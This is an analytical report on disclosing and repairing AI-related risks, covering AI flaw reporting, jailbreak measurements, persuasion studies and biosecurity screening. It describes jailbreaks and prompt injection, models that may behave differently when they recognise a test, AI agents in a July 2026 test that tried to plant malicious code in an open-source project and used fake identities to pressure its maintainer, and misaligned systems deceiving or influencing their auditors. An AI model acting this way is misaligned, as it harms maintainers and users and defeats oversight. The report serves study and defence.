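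Most of the year's discoveries also came from outside Glasswing. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 flaws, about 0.5% of those published in 2026 at the time of its count. Partners may have published others under their own names, but many researchers were evidently finding flaws with models that anyone could use. Much of the repair work would probably have happened without the early-access program, though later and perhaps while attacks were under way.

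A crisis produced the next increase in effort. After PHP2Shell and other critical flaws in October, Lambert (2026) guessed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people and money were going into patching. He took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. He may be right, but this follows the older pattern set by the internet worms, in which defenders mobilize once the danger is at full strength.

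The order of events therefore supports a limited version of the claim that early exposure strengthens defenses. The weak signs of 2025 led to little visible preparation outside a small group of specialists. A strong demonstration in April, and a tool that could find the flaws, led well-resourced companies to make thousands of repairs within months. Anthropic's dashboard counts flaws and patches rather than attacks, so it doesn't show whether those repairs made anyone safer. A comparison of break-ins at Glasswing's partners and at similar companies outside the program would show that.

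## Can flaws in AI models be reported and repaired like software bugs?

The flaws that AI found for Glasswing's partners were in ordinary software, and an engineer could usually fix one by changing some code. AI models also have flaws. In two cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lawyers filed court briefs citing case law that a language model had made up. These cases are harder to classify than Heartbleed, which was clearly a bug. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) ask whether such a case is an unfortunate but expected result of the model's known error rate or a sign of a deeper problem that someone should report.

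### Why a model's flaw is hard to pin down

Programmers write software as explicit instructions, so a flaw is usually in specific lines of code. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers that its developer sets by training rather than by hand. If the model invents court rulings, its developer can't fix the flaw by deleting a line of code.

A model can also answer the same question well on one try and badly on the next, and people expect some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is almost useless to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for new training data. But an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures are also serious enough to report even if they happen only once.

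Repairs to a model are hard to check because its failures can occur by chance. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100 attempts, and its developer announces a fix. Even if the fix did nothing, a tester would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The tester would need about 300 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. By contrast, a tester could check whether a server was still vulnerable to Heartbleed by sending a single message with a false length.

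The same flaw may appear in many companies' models at once. Software vendors share flaws too, but usually because they share code, and a fix to that code helps all of them. AI companies that trained their models separately may each have to find their own fix, and they haven't always done so. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) describes how researchers reported a weakness that affected several companies' language systems. They got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix it at the time.

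People may also disagree about whether a behavior is a flaw. McGregor and colleagues found that the same answer could be harmful or harmless depending on why the user wanted it, and that some religious images are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. Cattell and colleagues worry that someone with a political grievance can cherry-pick examples to make a fair model look biased, and that a vendor can dishonestly dismiss a valid complaint by citing statistics that outsiders can't check.

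### What AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found no reporting channel at 96 (36%). Only 48 companies mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies, so the percentages in the table describe a small group.

| Problem | What happens | Share of policies that accept reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | An outsider copies a model by studying its answers | 90% |
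| Adversarial examples | Small changes to an input cause a wrong answer | 80% |
| Prompt injection | A model follows instructions hidden in something it reads, such as a web page | 71% |
| Harmful output | A model produces dangerous or abusive material | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | A user gets around a model's safeguards | 27% |
| Hallucination | A model makes something up | 17% |

Companies are most willing to hear about problems that resemble ordinary security breaches. Most of the public incidents Piao and colleagues studied involved harmful or false content, which is near the bottom of the table. The lawyers' invented cases would fall in the last row.

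The companies have a fair reason for this, since they can't repair hallucination one report at a time, and people can produce jailbreaks in large numbers. Some companies take complaints about content through a separate form, but someone who reports a problem that way may get no reward and no promise of an answer. As a result, these problems get less of the attention that made disclosure work for software.

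### A yardstick for flaws

CERT/CC, the clearinghouse for software flaws, considered early on how its methods might apply to AI. Spring and Householder (2021) imagined giving flaws in machine learning the same kind of catalog numbers as software flaws. Academic researchers already knew a lot about such flaws, but Spring and Householder saw no clear channel for passing that knowledge on.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a fuller process three years later. They define a flaw as unexpected model behavior that doesn't fit the purpose and limits the designers set for the model. This definition is broader than the one used in security, because nobody has to attack the model or break a rule. It also requires the vendor to first publish a model card, which describes the model's purpose and known limits.

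A person who finds a flaw sends the vendor sample inputs, the model's faulty outputs, and an argument that those outputs contradict the model's card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and then whether the behavior violates the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the person can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's private data. When a report succeeds, the samples are added to a set of tests that is rerun periodically, because the flaw may return in a later version of the model.

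The private report and the appeal come from software security, where bug-bounty platforms and the organization behind the catalog numbers already settle disputes. The main change is that flaws are judged against each vendor's own promises. The drawback is that a vendor can reduce the number of reportable flaws by promising less. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that many flaws are not reportable under the French company Mistral's sparse card for a base model, which is meant for others to build on. As a partial answer, they propose adding any widespread use of a model to its card, even if the vendor never intended that use.

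Flaw reporting for AI models had a large trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, against a model card that the organizers had deliberately written to claim too much. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and a panel from OLMo's safety program paid $7,400 in total.

Most participants began by submitting a single prompt that made the model say something harmful, as they would with a software flaw. The panel sent most of these back because one failure doesn't show a systematic problem. It then offered $50 for interesting single failures and $500 for systematic ones. The panel received so many jailbreaks that it stopped paying $50 for them after the first day. One security engineer was annoyed by both decisions, but after several conversations with the panel he learned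 to gather broader evidence and earned $2,350.

McGregor and colleagues describe each review as a small peer review, and they doubt that the event would have worked without in-person help, which would be hard to provide for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The event also rewarded people for showing that OLMo's documentation needed to change. A more accurate model card helps users decide what to trust, but like a security advisory issued without a patch, it leaves the flaw in place.

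### FLARE-AI

At a 2024 workshop, researchers called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programs at AI companies and better ways to share findings. Shayne Longpre of MIT and others developed these ideas in a 2025 paper. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the reporting website FLARE-AI as the culmination of that work. The university runs CERT/CC, whose staff advised the project. By 2024, CERT/CC had itself coordinated the response to some AI flaws, and Householder and colleagues had written up the lessons.

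*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. One form had 53 fields and another had 7. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and many researchers didn't know the systems existed. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several different forms, and there was little evidence that the companies passed reports on to competitors.

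A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a detailed report can fill up to 30.

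The site then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests recipients based on the systems involved. The reporter can download the report or send it to any number of AI companies, government agencies and incident databases. If CERT/CC receives it, its staff can check whether other products have the same weakness, assign catalog numbers and arrange disclosure with all the affected companies.

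FLARE-AI borrows private notice and outside coordination from software security. Like the 2025 paper, it accepts a much wider range of problems, including ones that involve no attacker. It also makes it easy to notify many companies at once, which helps when many models share a flaw. But as with any embargo, having more recipients makes a leak more likely.

The site can't enforce a deadline because it doesn't store reports centrally, so it can't publish one that a company has ignored. Pressure has to come from the finder or from a coordinator such as CERT/CC. In 2023, for example, researchers at Google and elsewhere found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, and gave OpenAI 90 days before they published. But a deadline works best when the company can finish a repair in time, and it is often unclear what would count as a finished repair to a model.

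It is also unclear how much people use FLARE-AI. Several organizations committed to receiving its reports, and security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how FLARE-AI affects the number of reports and the speed of responses. They judge that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" its software equivalent.

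### What counts as a repair

A developer can put a filter around a model, train the model further, or limit what the whole system is able to do.

A filter checks users' requests or the model's answers and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the filter for every customer at once, so changing the filter is usually the quickest repair. But a filter can miss a harmful request if someone rewords it, and a stricter filter blocks more legitimate requests.

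In the DEF CON trial, when a filter called WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo to answer again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. The mistake was in how the two programs were connected, so people could fix it much like a normal bug. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testers concentrate too much on models and overlook problems in the systems around them. If they are right, some supposed model flaws may be easier to repair than they look.

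Further training changes the model itself by showing it examples of better behavior, and the improvement may extend to similar cases that nobody reported. But training usually makes a failure rarer without ruling it out. Suppose it reduces the failure rate from 1 in 100 attempts to 1 in 10,000. An ordinary user will probably never see the problem again. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who automates 10,000 has a 63% chance. The developer might notice so many attempts and close the account, which is another reason to combine several defenses.

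Limits on the system can be the most complete repair, because they don't depend on how the model behaves. If an assistant has no permission to send email, a hidden instruction can't trick it into emailing someone's private files, but its owner can't use it to send email either. Cattell and colleagues mention a milder example from the security company Proofpoint. Outsiders could copy Proofpoint's email-filtering model by studying the scores it gave to messages, and the remedy was to reveal less information. Such limits do little when the text of an answer is itself harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

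All of these repairs are weaker for open-weight models. The maker can release an improved version, but it can't change or recall the copies that people have already downloaded. For some flaws, this resembles slow patching of software. A business whose assistant is open to prompt injection is the likely victim, so it has a good reason to install the new version. But with misuse, the attacker would have to install the repair and will prefer the old version. Someone running a model privately can also switch off any filter around it and train the model to drop its refusals.

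Developers can try to prevent this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this approach was effective for open-weight protein models and removed little else, but didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Anyone with the weights and suitable data can fine-tune a model.

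The time a repair takes to spread (*S* in the timing condition) can be close to zero for a model on the developer's own computers, which is shorter than for almost any ordinary software. For misuse of an open-weight model, that time has no upper limit.

### Have safeguards become stronger?

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tries to get around companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) described an increase from about ten minutes to about seven hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

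Davies reported that getting help with biological misuse took hours, while getting help with other harmful requests took minutes. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak than less capable ones, and he credited the gains in protection to engineering effort. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that more capable models did not try to cheat more or less often in its hacking tests, though every model did so sometimes. Its researchers concluded that the details of training largely determine this behavior. Companies therefore can't count on these flaws going away as models become more capable, but they can reduce them through deliberate work.

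That is encouraging for exposure hardening, since companies seem to have made the most progress on a danger that had received a lot of attention, but it doesn't show that public exposure caused the progress. The British government's announcement of the results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. Private reports from AISI and the companies' own testing could explain much of the improvement. Comparing two models can't separate these causes, and a 40-fold gain between them may not be typical of the industry. The evidence fits private reporting followed by repair, as in coordinated disclosure, at least as well as it fits learning from public release.

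Seven hours of expert work is also a modest obstacle for a determined group. If the group finds a method that works on many requests and shares it, the next attacker may need only minutes. A company that runs its own model can block the method for everybody if it finds out about it. Davies reported that open-weight models were far easier to jailbreak, and their makers cannot block a method for everybody once the weights are released.

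Perhaps the biggest difference from software is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenSSL's length check works the same way whether a message comes from a tester or an attacker. Training a model against a reported behavior may stop that behavior in general, or only when the situation looks like a test.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. Neither model attempted sabotage spontaneously, but the institute couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized the test.

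The same doubt would apply to a repair. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The problems emerged in tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked. Suppose a developer trained a later model not to do this, and it attacked less often in a replay of the test. The lower attack rate alone wouldn't show whether the model was safer or only better at spotting the test.

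## What happens when there is nothing to patch?

In 2019 criminals used AI to imitate the voice of a company's chief executive on the phone and tricked the company into sending them money. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, rather than a software flaw. That habit is reliable almost all the time, and nobody wants to give it up. Shevlane and Dafoe use this case to explain why they expect AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws.

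In their view, digital systems are much easier to repair on a large scale than physical or social ones. AI is especially likely to interfere with social systems because it automates activities that used to need a person. A program that talks or writes like a person can replace one wherever people deal with each other at a distance, such as on social media, in online banking or on the phone. The attacker may then be exploiting an ordinary part of social life, and changing it could be very disruptive.

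When AI text generators appeared, some people proposed simply warning the public that more of what they read would be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this could place a heavy burden on readers and make them distrust true reports too. Software users who learn of a flaw can often switch off the faulty feature, but readers have no similar option when any article might be fake.

They also ask who would learn from a publication. If the threat is fake accounts on Facebook, the main defender is Facebook, whose own researchers could probably have made the discovery. Facebook would then learn little from the publication, while less skilled attackers might learn a lot.

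This is a good reason not to assume that publishing AI research favors defenders. But it is an argument about averages, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that many misuses will have some technical, institutional or behavioral solution.

### Can defenders detect the AI instead?

If people can't stop trusting voices, perhaps a machine can tell them which voices are fake. Shevlane and Dafoe have two doubts about this.

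Shevlane and Dafoe's first doubt is that attackers can train against a detector. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, partly to learn to recognize such text. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Its accuracy recovered only after they trained it on many of these new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering, which Shevlane and Dafoe see as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

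Their second doubt is that catching the fake chief executive might require somebody to monitor phone calls, pay for a lot of computing and put up with false alarms. Suppose one call in 100,000 is fake, and a detector catches 99% of the fakes but also flags 1% of genuine calls. In a million calls it would catch about 10 fakes and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so people would soon ignore it. Detection is more promising where fakes are a larger share of the calls checked, for example if a bank checks only calls that ask for unusual transfers.

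### What exactly is missing?

"Unpatchable" can describe several different problems, and early notice helps with some more than others.

| Problem | Example | What early notice can do |
|---|---|---|
| A repair exists but spreads slowly | A vaccine that factories must make and clinics must give, or new locks for a whole building | Give people a head start on production and delivery |
| People value the weakness | Trust in a familiar voice | Prompt people to add checks around the habit |
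| No adequate defense exists | A virus with no vaccine or treatment | Start research, or persuade people not to create the danger |
| The threat adapts to the defense | A text generator trained against detectors, or possibly a misaligned AI system | Give defenders an advantage that they have to keep renewing |

A threat with no good defense today can become easier to defend against. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe cited drone attacks on airports and oil facilities as having no cheap, effective defense, because a drone can approach many targets from many directions. If someone developed an affordable way to stop drones, the only remaining problem would be installing it everywhere.

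A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, may be the hardest case. Toner leaves it out of her argument for adaptation buffers, so that argument isn't a reason to expect safety from misaligned AI. People have long experience with new tools falling into the wrong hands, she writes, but none with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adapting over time would work. Human criminals adapt too, but a system that can deceive its overseers may give those overseers no warning that a defense has stopped working. A weak system's attempts at deception also may not show people what a stronger system would do.

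### Persuasion

AI persuasion exploits a trait people value, the willingness to change their minds when they hear a good argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text chats about British policies. The AI moved opinions further than every human group tested. It beat elite debaters, some of them world champions, by 4.6 percentage points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In a separate experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7.

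The experiments tested two possible responses. In the first, forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive. In the second, the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A chat platform could impose such a limit, but many users like chatbots because they give long answers quickly, and a campaign that runs its own model could ignore the limit.

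Audiences can't easily protect themselves by spotting falsehoods either. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the audience's sense of being lied to.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

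The danger also looks smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The 1-point change could have been chance, though a broader measure of opinion did show a small effect. Four in ten users of the stealth chatbots never saw the subject mentioned.

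Participants gave their opinions right after the open conversation, when some of the stealth arguments were weeks old. This timing favored the open conversation, but even among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject within the last day, the stealth effect was less than a third as large. The stealth instructions were also deliberately mild, and a company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect.

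Velez and colleagues suggest a defense that doesn't depend on users being suspicious. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly ask it the same questions and check whether its answers change. A company might evade this by slanting answers only for selected users, and auditing popular chatbots wouldn't catch a campaign that contacts voters with its own chatbot. Still, the check is practical, and a few organizations could run it for everyone.

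The European Union chose to require labels. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has obliged chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such labels on 1,500 British adults. Their chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. When the label also disclosed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and how, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

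That kind of notice works only if the campaign is honest about its aims. A general warning avoids this problem. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade them and that it may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in opinion by about half. They didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, which is some reassurance that warnings don't make people distrust everything.

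This is a modest success for early exposure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their policy issues and their chatbot's instructions from a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg's group, and reported a partial defense about a year after it appeared. But campaigns can also learn from that experiment which instructions persuade best. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues published their data but withheld most of the transcripts, partly for privacy and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Withholding the transcripts resembles leaving the exploit code out of a security advisory.

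It is also unclear how well the warnings would work outside an experiment. Participants saw them just before the conversation, and people may stop noticing a message they see every day.

### Biology

With biological weapons, even a warning that contains no method can do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons program. The paper defines an information hazard as true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it.

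They give examples of both openness and secrecy causing problems. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Their paper raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. Some experts thought the researchers should never have published it. Others credited it with showing that vaccines alone weren't enough and with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

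In 2013 other researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new botulinum toxin, because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. This made it harder for other laboratories to develop a treatment and delayed the discovery of a mistake. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claims about how new the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked.

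Lewis and colleagues conclude that researchers should disclose such information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. They would also require a stronger reason to disclose when the worst case is worse. For the toxin, the worst case was probably a new weapon of terror, and they lean toward at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, it was a smallpox outbreak that vaccines couldn't stop, so raising the alarm might not be a good enough reason to publish.

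Biologists also can't safely demonstrate a working attack, which is one of the best ways to get a software vendor's attention. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a gap in the screening of DNA orders to take as few steps as possible toward an actual biological hazard. Making the dangerous material could be a crime, and showing that the method works could help attackers. A company or government that doubts the warning may therefore have to act without the kind of proof that software vendors often demand.

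A controlled trial can provide some evidence without creating a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given tasks that modeled the work of making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group had completed the core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

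The trial began four months after OpenAI's warning about novices and biological threats, and it suggests that hands-on laboratory work was still a serious obstacle that summer. But only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The AI group also got further on most intermediate steps. A pooled analysis estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the plausible range ran from a reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

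The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later, in February 2026. Closed models have recently led open-weight ones in hacking by about the same amount of time. If dangerous biological abilities spread as quickly, the results of a trial like this would appear at about the time anyone could download a model similar to the ones tested.

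### Is "unpatchable" too strong?

People can often reduce the harm from an ability without fixing the weakness it exploits. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Society can avoid harmful uses by making them harder or more costly, defend against them so that they fail, or remedy the damage afterwards.

In the case of the fake chief executive, avoidance might mean prosecuting voice fraud. Defense could mean that the company requires a second employee to approve large payments, and remedy could mean that its bank tries to recover the money. Employees could still trust familiar voices in ordinary calls. This is a strong reply to Shevlane and Dafoe, because changing a payment procedure is much easier than changing how people recognize each other. The reply is weaker when criminals call people at home, where there is no second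 employee to approve a payment.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same method to other threats. If AI-made fakes mislead voters, a government could investigate openly and, in an extreme case, rerun the election, as Germany and Malawi have done for other reasons. If hackers cut the electricity, backup generators can keep hospitals running.

Their suggestions are less convincing on the risk of losing control to AI decision-makers. They propose human approval for important decisions, strict audits and, as a remedy, removing harmful AI systems from powerful positions, which assumes that people still have the power to remove them. Human approval and audits are also less reliable if AI is very persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could try to influence the people who audit it.

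Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that a biological attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skills as well as information. Governments can make these harder to acquire now by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Toner would add drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses, along with the capacity to produce them quickly.

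None of these measures is as complete as a software patch, but together they can prevent most of the harm. If avoidance, defense and remedy each independently halve the harm, an eighth remains. That would be an excellent result for fraud, though criminals would cancel it out if AI let them attempt eight times as many frauds. Reducing the chance of an engineered pandemic from 40% to 5% would be a great achievement, but the remaining risk would still be alarming. Partial measures are therefore most reassuring for threats that cause many small losses.

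How fast these measures arrive depends on who has to act. A company can change its payment rules in a week, but vaccine factories take years to build. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. They attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments' record on resilience has been "underwhelming". When they wrote, they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support.

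Toner is also pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, perhaps along with economic and political upheaval. Her argument is a reasonable case for starting early, but it doesn't show that the defenses will be ready.

### Winning restraint instead of a repair

An early warning can also persuade people not to create a danger they couldn't defend against. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and natural life consistently uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little protection from it. The natural predators of bacteria might not be able to attack it either.

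The scientists thought nobody could make mirror bacteria for at least a decade. They didn't expect existing countermeasures to be adequate, and they recommended that nobody try to create the bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support such attempts. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks.

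In 2025 researchers discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Some scientists objected that the danger was too speculative to justify restrictions. Researchers also disagreed about which earlier steps to stop, since individual mirror molecules may be useful as medicines and can't reproduce.

The warning about mirror life was much better timed than the dispute over bird flu that began in 2011. Scientists had already made a dangerous flu virus spread more easily between mammals when an American advisory board recommended against publishing their papers. Researchers declared a moratorium, but Lewis and colleagues report that it was later mostly lifted, with new rules for vetting proposals. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to look for such hazards before doing the work, as those who warned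 about mirror life did.

Restraint was also unusually easy with mirror life. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, the work needed large investments, and no company was making money from mirror bacteria. Restraint is much harder with persuasive chatbots, because many organizations can already build or rent them and have commercial or political reasons to use them. Even for mirror life, the commitments are mostly voluntary, and no one has yet had to keep them when a working mirror cell would be easy to make.

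## Can a dangerous AI ability be disclosed in a coordinated way?

Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw relies on a vendor, a patch and a deadline after which the finder can publish. When someone finds a dangerous ability in an AI model, all three may be missing. The developer can restrict its own model, but competitors will probably have similar ones within months, so the warning has to reach the people attackers might target, who need a defense that may not exist. If those people do nothing, the finder can't easily threaten to publish, because a working method could hurt the public far more than it would embarrass anyone responsible.

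AI developers have borrowed the practice anyway, and it has worked best where somebody could make a repair.

### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in fluent English. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full version. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is an older name for coordinated disclosure. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

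OpenAI and its partners spent those nine months measuring the risk. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half the size. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's output about 95% of the time. It considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

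The full model stayed exclusive for only six of the nine months. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI had said from the start that others could reproduce its work. The release shows that an embargo on an AI ability can be short when the method is already public.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake-news generator Grover, also started from computer security but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used threat modeling, the security practice of working out what an attacker wants and can do. The best existing detectors could tell Grover's articles from human ones 73% of the time, while a detector built from Grover itself could do so 92% of the time. The paper argued that defenders therefore needed access to strong generators, much as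 programmers needed fuzzers. Even so, the team at first gave Grover's largest version only to researchers who applied for it. Hugh Zhang made the exposure argument more directly in *The Gradient*, writing that people had learned to doubt photographs because everybody knew about Photoshop, and that they could learn to doubt text in the same way.

OpenAI's delay produced useful measurements but no lasting defense. In January 2023 the company released a new detector for text from more recent models. It caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it within six months. A detector for text from earlier, weaker models had been much easier to build.

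The large-scale fakery that OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 didn't appear in 2019. OpenAI reported that November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and none became prominent after the full release either, so the delay probably wasn't what prevented it. Misuse came later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence campaigns that had used its services, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience that way. OpenAI had correctly predicted the kind of misuse but expected it several years too soon. Defenders could have used those years to prepare, but nobody was responsible for doing so.

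### A repair for DNA screening

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for potentially dangerous sequences. A Microsoft team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, tested whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this check. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the software often failed to recognize them.

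The team kept the finding confidential for months while it worked on a fix with the software's makers and users, including four DNA synthesis companies (Horvitz, *The Paraphrase Project*). The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science holds the sensitive data and decides who may see it.

*Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the software flagged 97% of the variants after the repair. The trade publication GlobalSpec applies the 97% only to the most dangerous sequences and says the other 3% still get through. It also says the variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins. This uncertainty is partly a result of good practice, because the team showed the gap without making anything hazardous. *The limits of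 sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a harder test in which two of four repaired programs held up without further changes and the other two improved after upgrades.

This is the best example so far of coordinated disclosure for an AI ability, and it worked because DNA synthesis companies could make the repair. Nobody changed the protein-design tools, many of which anyone can download. But a design on a computer is harmless until somebody turns it into physical DNA, which is why *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a "key choke point." The synthesis companies could act as the vendor because there were few enough of them to keep a secret and they already had screening software to update. They also cooperated without any public threat, presumably because a company that sells DNA has its own strong reasons not to supply a weapon.

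The repair has no effect at a company that doesn't install it or doesn't screen orders. It covers altered versions of known dangers, but an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which newly invented proteins will be dangerous remains a significant challenge. Early notice gave the screeners time to respond to one method, and they will need more notices as the design tools improve.

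### A warning about encryption

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither affected a system in use, so the company could describe both openly.

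On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the American agency that both breaks and protects codes, announced with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). The two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Before publishing, they told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery.

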